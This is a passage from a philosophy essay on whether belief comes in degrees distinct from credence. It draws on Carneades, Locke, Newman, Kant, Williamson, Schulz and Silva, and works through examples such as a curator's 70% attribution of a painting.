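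According to Williamson, people's disposition to rely on a proposition does come in degrees. A person may be willing to rely on something when little is at stake but not when a lot is. This disposition could perhaps be called "partial belief", but it isn't the same as credence. Lottie may be completely unwilling to rely on the claim that her ticket will lose, because she relies instead on the claim that its chance of losing is 0.9999. Similarly, the curator might plan her week around the 70% figure without relying on the attribution at all. Her credence would be fully justified, but it wouldn't follow that she even partly believed the attribution.

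## Whether weaker justification can license a weaker belief

Even if a credence of 0.7 is not a partial belief, a weakly held belief might be. People say that they firmly believe one thing and are only half convinced of another. If they are describing how strongly they believe each thing, rather than how likely they think it is, then belief itself comes in strengths. The curator's partial justification might then license a weak belief in the attribution, which would be an option between believing it outright and merely having a credence in it. This differs from Hawthorne and colleagues' view that "believe" always stands for a weak state, because here the same kind of belief can be weak or strong.

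### Older views about assent

Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in Athens in the second century BC, had to answer the Stoic objection that sceptics who assent to nothing can't act. He replied that a person can follow a plausible impression without assenting to it. In Cicero's example, a wise man boards a sound ship with a good helmsman for a short trip in calm weather. He doesn't know that he will arrive safely, but he sails because he finds it plausible that he will.

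According to Sextus Empiricus, Carneades also graded plausible impressions. Some are plausible taken alone, some have no other impression pulling against them, and some have also survived testing. For example, a man in a dark room takes a coil of rope for a snake and jumps over it. He notices it doesn't move, but he remembers snakes are sluggish in winter, so he tests the impression by prodding the coil with a stick. Sextus adds that a plausible impression is enough for trivial matters, while anything that affects our happiness calls for a tested one. Carneades's successors disagreed about whether following an impression involved belief. Clitomachus thought it didn't, but others took Carneades to let the wise hold opinions, as long as they recognised them as opinions.

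Locke held in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that assent itself comes in degrees. He wrote that the grounds of probability are "the measure whereby its several degrees are, or ought to be regulated". H. H. Price points out in *Degrees of Assent* that this rule raises two questions about any belief: whether the person is justified in assenting at all, and whether she is justified in assenting so firmly. The curator might be justified in assenting to the attribution, but not in assenting without reservation. Price thinks this is common sense, and suggests that surprise is a rough guide to firmness. Someone who hears blackbirds sounding the alarm around a hawthorn bush at dusk might say he wouldn't be altogether surprised to find an owl in it, which expresses the lowest degree of assent.

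Newman (1870), in *Assent considered as Unconditional*, denied that assent has degrees. Evidence can make a conclusion more or less probable, so inference has degrees, but a person either assents or doesn't. "We might as well talk of degrees of truth as of degrees of assent," he wrote. If the curator says she half assents to the attribution, she means that she is inclined to assent, or that she assents one moment and not the next. She can assent to the attribution's being *probable*, but that assent is as complete as any other.

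Newman based this on how people actually think. They go on assenting to things long after they have forgotten the reasons, and they sometimes stop assenting although the reasons seem as strong as ever. A mathematician may check a long proof repeatedly and still not assent to the result until colleagues confirm it. Newman also pointed out that Locke breaks his own rule. Locke says that some propositions are so nearly certain that we assent to them as firmly as if they were perfectly proved, though his rule requires slightly less firm assent. Newman thought the rule was at fault, since we assent fully to the proposition that Great Britain is an island without having a geometrical proof of it.

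Price concedes that Locke was inconsistent, but he thinks most of Newman's observations show only that people often break Locke's rule and that assent isn't the same as inference. Assent and inference could differ and still both have degrees. Price adds that if assent were all or nothing, a reasonable person would often have to suspend judgment until conclusive evidence turned up. This last point is weaker, because Newman thinks people can reasonably give complete assent to things they can't prove.

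Newman answers the objection that people speak of firm and weak assent by saying that the strength belongs to what accompanies the assent, such as emotion, imagination or habit. For example, we assent more energetically to recent events that we have studied closely than to the assassination of Julius Caesar, though we are equally certain of both. *Doxastic Gradualism Without Credences* defends a similar modern view, on which confidence is a feeling about one's own thinking and not an attitude that comes in degrees. To answer Newman, we need to identify a kind of strength that isn't just a feeling.

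In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant ranks opinion, belief and knowledge by their grounds. Opinion has grounds that are insufficient even for the person who holds it, belief has grounds that are sufficient for her but not objectively, and knowledge has grounds that are sufficient in both ways. *On Believing and Being Convinced* (Silva 2025), drawing on Christopher Benzenberg's reading of Kant, explains that belief here means *Glaube*, or faith, which rests on practical grounds and involves the strongest degree of assent, as knowledge does. The curator has some evidence but no relevant practical grounds, so Kant would allow her only an opinion, not a belief. Silva finds a different ranking in Kant that concerns strength alone, in which opinion is weakest, then conviction, then certainty.

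Kant also suggests using bets, rather than feelings, to measure the strength of a belief. A man who speaks with complete assurance may be willing to bet one ducat on what he says, but not ten. When the larger bet is proposed, he notices for the first time that he could be wrong.

### Relying on a belief when more is at stake

Williamson uses much the same idea to explain how strong an outright belief is. On his account, the higher the stakes at which a person is still willing to rely on a belief, the stronger the belief is.

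*Practical reasoning and degrees of outright belief* (Schulz 2021) illustrates this with Ada, who is going to a bar that sometimes asks for identification. She believes that her ID is in her purse and that she is well, and leaves without checking either. On the way to the airport, she has the same two beliefs but checks her purse, while still taking it for granted that she is well. Her belief about her health is stronger, because she relies on it in both situations.

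Some philosophers would say that Ada stops believing she has her ID when she sets off for the airport. Ganson's account had a similar result for the curator when the printer called. If beliefs can be stronger or weaker, we can avoid this result by saying that Ada believes she has her ID throughout, but that her belief is too weak to rely on when a mistake would make her miss her flight.

A belief can be stronger in this sense than another belief that has a higher credence. Suppose the curator remembers that the museum's library closes at six, and is 98% confident of it. She plans her afternoon around the closing time without considering that she might be wrong. She also has one of 1,000 tickets in a staff raffle with a prize of £100, so she is 99.9% confident that her ticket will lose. If she took it for granted that the ticket will lose, she should be willing to sell it for a penny. She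 isn't, because she relies only on the claim that it will *very probably* lose. Her belief about the library is therefore stronger, even though she is more confident about the raffle.

Schulz suggests that bets could distinguish a weak outright belief from a high credence. A bet that wins $1 or loses $100 has the same odds as one that wins $100 or loses $10,000. Someone who is 98% confident would lose $1.02 on average by taking the first bet and $102 by taking the second, so on the basis of her credence she should refuse both. Someone with a weak outright belief treats the proposition as true when little is at stake, so she would take the first bet, at least if $100 is a small amount for her, but refuse the second. One refusal wouldn't prove much, because people may also refuse bets out of dislike of risk, which tests of credence have to allow for too.

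### What a stronger belief should aim at

Schulz assumes that a person ought to believe something outright only if she knows it. He then asks what a stronger belief should aim at. One possibility, which Williamson considers, is that a belief of strength 1 requires knowing something, a belief of strength 2 requires knowing that one knows it, and so on.

Schulz gives several reasons against this. When Ada is on her way to the airport, she needs to find out whether the ID is in her purse. She can do this by opening the purse, without learning anything about her own state of mind. When people ask themselves "Do I really know this?" because a lot is at stake, they are often just checking the original claim, for instance by asking whether they might be misremembering. Hardly anyone asks whether she knows that she knows that she knows something, however important it is. Schulz also mentions that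 a creature without the concept of knowledge could trust some of its beliefs more than others, though he gives this less weight.

He prefers to say that the knowledge itself can be stronger. Two people can both be tall although one is taller, and similarly, two people can both know something although one of them more than meets the standard for knowing it. Ada may have known where her ID was before she opened her purse, but she knows it better afterwards. Schulz's norm is that one ought to

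believe *p* outright to degree *n* if and only if one knows *p* by meeting an epistemic standard of height *n*, and no higher one.

A standard of height 1 is the minimum for knowledge. Schulz doesn't say what the standard measures. It might measure justification, or how easily the person could have been wrong. A belief can be too weak as well as too strong under this norm, as under the matching norm for credence.

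It treats conjunctions differently, though. Suppose an ideal reasoner knows one thing to degree 2 and another to degree 3. Their conjunction follows from the two, so she can know it to at least degree 2. But each of them follows from the conjunction, so she can't know the conjunction to a higher degree than she knows the first. She therefore knows it to degree 2, and adding more conjuncts that she knows at least as well doesn't change this. Normic support follows this rule too, but credences don't. Schulz notes that rational *belief* need not follow it either, for instance if a belief is rational whenever it is likely to be knowledge.

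Schulz's norm doesn't let the curator have even a weak belief in the attribution. She doesn't know who made the picture, so she should believe the attribution to degree 0. A genuine bill of sale might let her believe it to degree 1, and a fingerprint in the paint might let her believe it more strongly. On this view, weaker justification licenses weaker belief only when it is good enough for knowledge. A weak belief at 70% would need a scale that starts below knowledge.

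### Being more or less convinced

Silva proposes such a scale, based on what people say about being convinced. A juror can become less convinced of someone's guilt and still be convinced of it. She can also be almost convinced, which implies that she isn't convinced yet. On Silva's view, being certain is being completely convinced, and thinking something is being at least somewhat convinced of it. The threshold for thinking something can be quite low. A doctor may think a patient has a certain disease because it is 52% likely and the most typical one for such a patient, and Silva finds it natural for the doctor to say he is at least somewhat convinced. The curator could surely say the same about the painter.

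Silva explains these degrees by comparing belief to fragility. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger proportion of the situations in which something struck it. Suppose Sam has looked in his wallet and seen only €10. His mother might ask to borrow €5, a shop might ask him for €9, or a juggler might ask whether he has any money. How much he has is relevant in each of these situations. Sam's degree of conviction that he has only €10 is the proportion of such situations in which he would rely on that claim, by saying it, acting on it or reasoning from it. This proportion excludes situations in which he has lost his evidence, has learned something that seems to count against the claim, or has started to think in a completely different way.

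Silva regards this as very similar to Schulz's account, but the two could give different answers. Suppose someone relies on a claim in every ordinary situation but never when much is at stake. If ordinary situations make up 95% of the total, her degree of conviction is 95%, although her belief is weak by Williamson's standard. Both measures are useful. If a colleague would rely on a train time for nearly every purpose, you can predict most of what she will do, but you may still want to know whether she would rely on it when being wrong would mean missing an interview.

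Silva argues that degrees of conviction can't be credences, partly because they don't behave like probabilities. Someone with a lottery ticket may be very slightly convinced that it will lose, say to degree 0.1. If this were a probability, she would have to be convinced to degree 0.9 that it will win, which is absurd. In an extreme case like Williamson's Lottie, a person could be highly confident of a claim without being convinced of it at all.

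Degrees of conviction aren't feelings either. Declan Smithies identifies belief with a feeling of conviction, but Silva points out that a person could have the feeling without being ready to rely on what she feels convinced of. If someone felt sure that the ice on a pond was thick but was unwilling to step on it, say that it was thick or make plans that depend on it, we wouldn't call her convinced. Silva allows that conviction may also have a felt side that usually accompanies the readiness to rely.

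How strongly someone is convinced also differs from how hard they are to persuade otherwise, which is how Gilbert Harman understood degrees of belief. A strong conviction can disappear quickly when the right evidence arrives, just as a sturdy glass can quickly become fragile if someone has a diamond blade.

This gives us a kind of strength that isn't a feeling, but Newman might not object to it. He was talking about the *act* of assenting, and he agreed that a habit of assenting can grow stronger. Sam may take it completely for granted that he has only €10 each time he relies on it, but he can be disposed to do so in a wider or narrower range of situations. If that is right, Newman's claim that there are no half-assents is compatible with the claim of Locke's followers that beliefs differ in strength.

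### Could the curator use a weak belief?

Silva says in passing that we should proportion our conviction to the strength of our evidence, but leaves most questions about justification aside. This principle doesn't settle how convinced the curator may be, because strength of evidence can't simply be probability. On Silva's view, a 99% probability that a lottery ticket will lose may license little conviction that it will, while the doctor can be somewhat convinced at a probability of 52%. If strength of evidence is normic support, the curator has none for the attribution, so she shouldn't be convinced of it to any degree.

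There is still a practical argument for letting her rely on the attribution a little. Suppose she is writing a label for the storeroom. Leaving out the question mark will save her one minute if the painter made the picture, but if he didn't, correcting the records will take her ten. At 70%, leaving it out costs her

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3 minutes

on average. Making the stakes smaller would reduce this loss but wouldn't turn it into a gain. However, if it would take her three minutes to work out what to do, she would do better to take the attribution for granted and write the label. If everything at stake were twice as large, the average loss would be 4.6 minutes, and she should stop and think. At 90% support, the average loss would be only 0.1 minutes, so the stakes could be up to thirty times as large before thinking was worthwhile. Better support would therefore justify a willingness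 to rely on the attribution at higher stakes, as Locke and Williamson might lead us to expect.

The argument works for people who would otherwise have to stop and think, but the curator has already done her thinking. She has "it's probably his" available as a premise, and can conclude from it at once that she should include the question mark. Relying on "it's his" would save her no effort and lose her 2.3 minutes on average. So a weak belief of this kind seems of little use to her, even when hardly anything is at stake.

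The curator's attitude also might not be a belief. Williamson says that someone can rely on a claim on a particular occasion without being disposed to rely on it enough to believe it. Engineers use Newtonian mechanics in their calculations although they know that it is strictly false. If it turned out to be true, they couldn't claim to have known it all along. The curator might likewise use the attribution as a working assumption while she decides which archive to visit. On Silva's view, she could even be convinced of it to a very low degree without thinking it true, just as one concrete block can be closer to fragile than another although neither is fragile.

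*Strong Knowledge, Weak Belief?* leaves even less room for a weak belief at 70%, because it defines outright belief more strictly, as the strongest belief state that knowledge implies. Schulz holds that someone can't coherently be in this state about something she believes she doesn't know, and the curator is aware that she doesn't know who made the picture.

### Is this only credence under another name?

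The calculation about the label used only how likely the attribution was and how bad a mistake would be. *Acting Upon Uncertain Beliefs* similarly argues that whether a person may accept something as a premise depends on her credence in it and on the choice she faces. If credence and stakes determine when people should rely on a proposition, "strength of belief" may just be a new way of describing when they should do so.

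Schulz answers a related objection that degrees of outright belief are superfluous because we could say instead that people rely on some beliefs only when little is at stake. He replies that saying this already commits us to degrees. Mass is useful in physics even if a particle's mass is nothing more than how it would behave, and degrees of belief could be useful in the same way. This seems right, but it doesn't show that these degrees aren't credences.

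A better reply is that relying on a proposition differs from being confident of it, even when the confidence explains the reliance, just as the temperature may settle whether you should wear a coat without being the same thing as wearing one. The library and raffle examples show that reliance and confidence can rank propositions in opposite orders, which couldn't happen if strength of belief were the same as credence.

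But this reply makes it harder to justify a weak belief at 70%. If a probability of 99.9% doesn't license relying at all on the claim that a raffle ticket will lose, a probability of 70% doesn't by itself license relying a little on the attribution. The curator would do better with a different kind of evidence, even if it were fairly weak. Suppose a dealer who is honest but sometimes careless with his records told her that he bought the picture from the painter's family. If that were false, there would be a mistake to explain. She might then reasonably take the attribution for granted when choosing which archive to visit first, but still check the dealer's records before sending anything to the printer.
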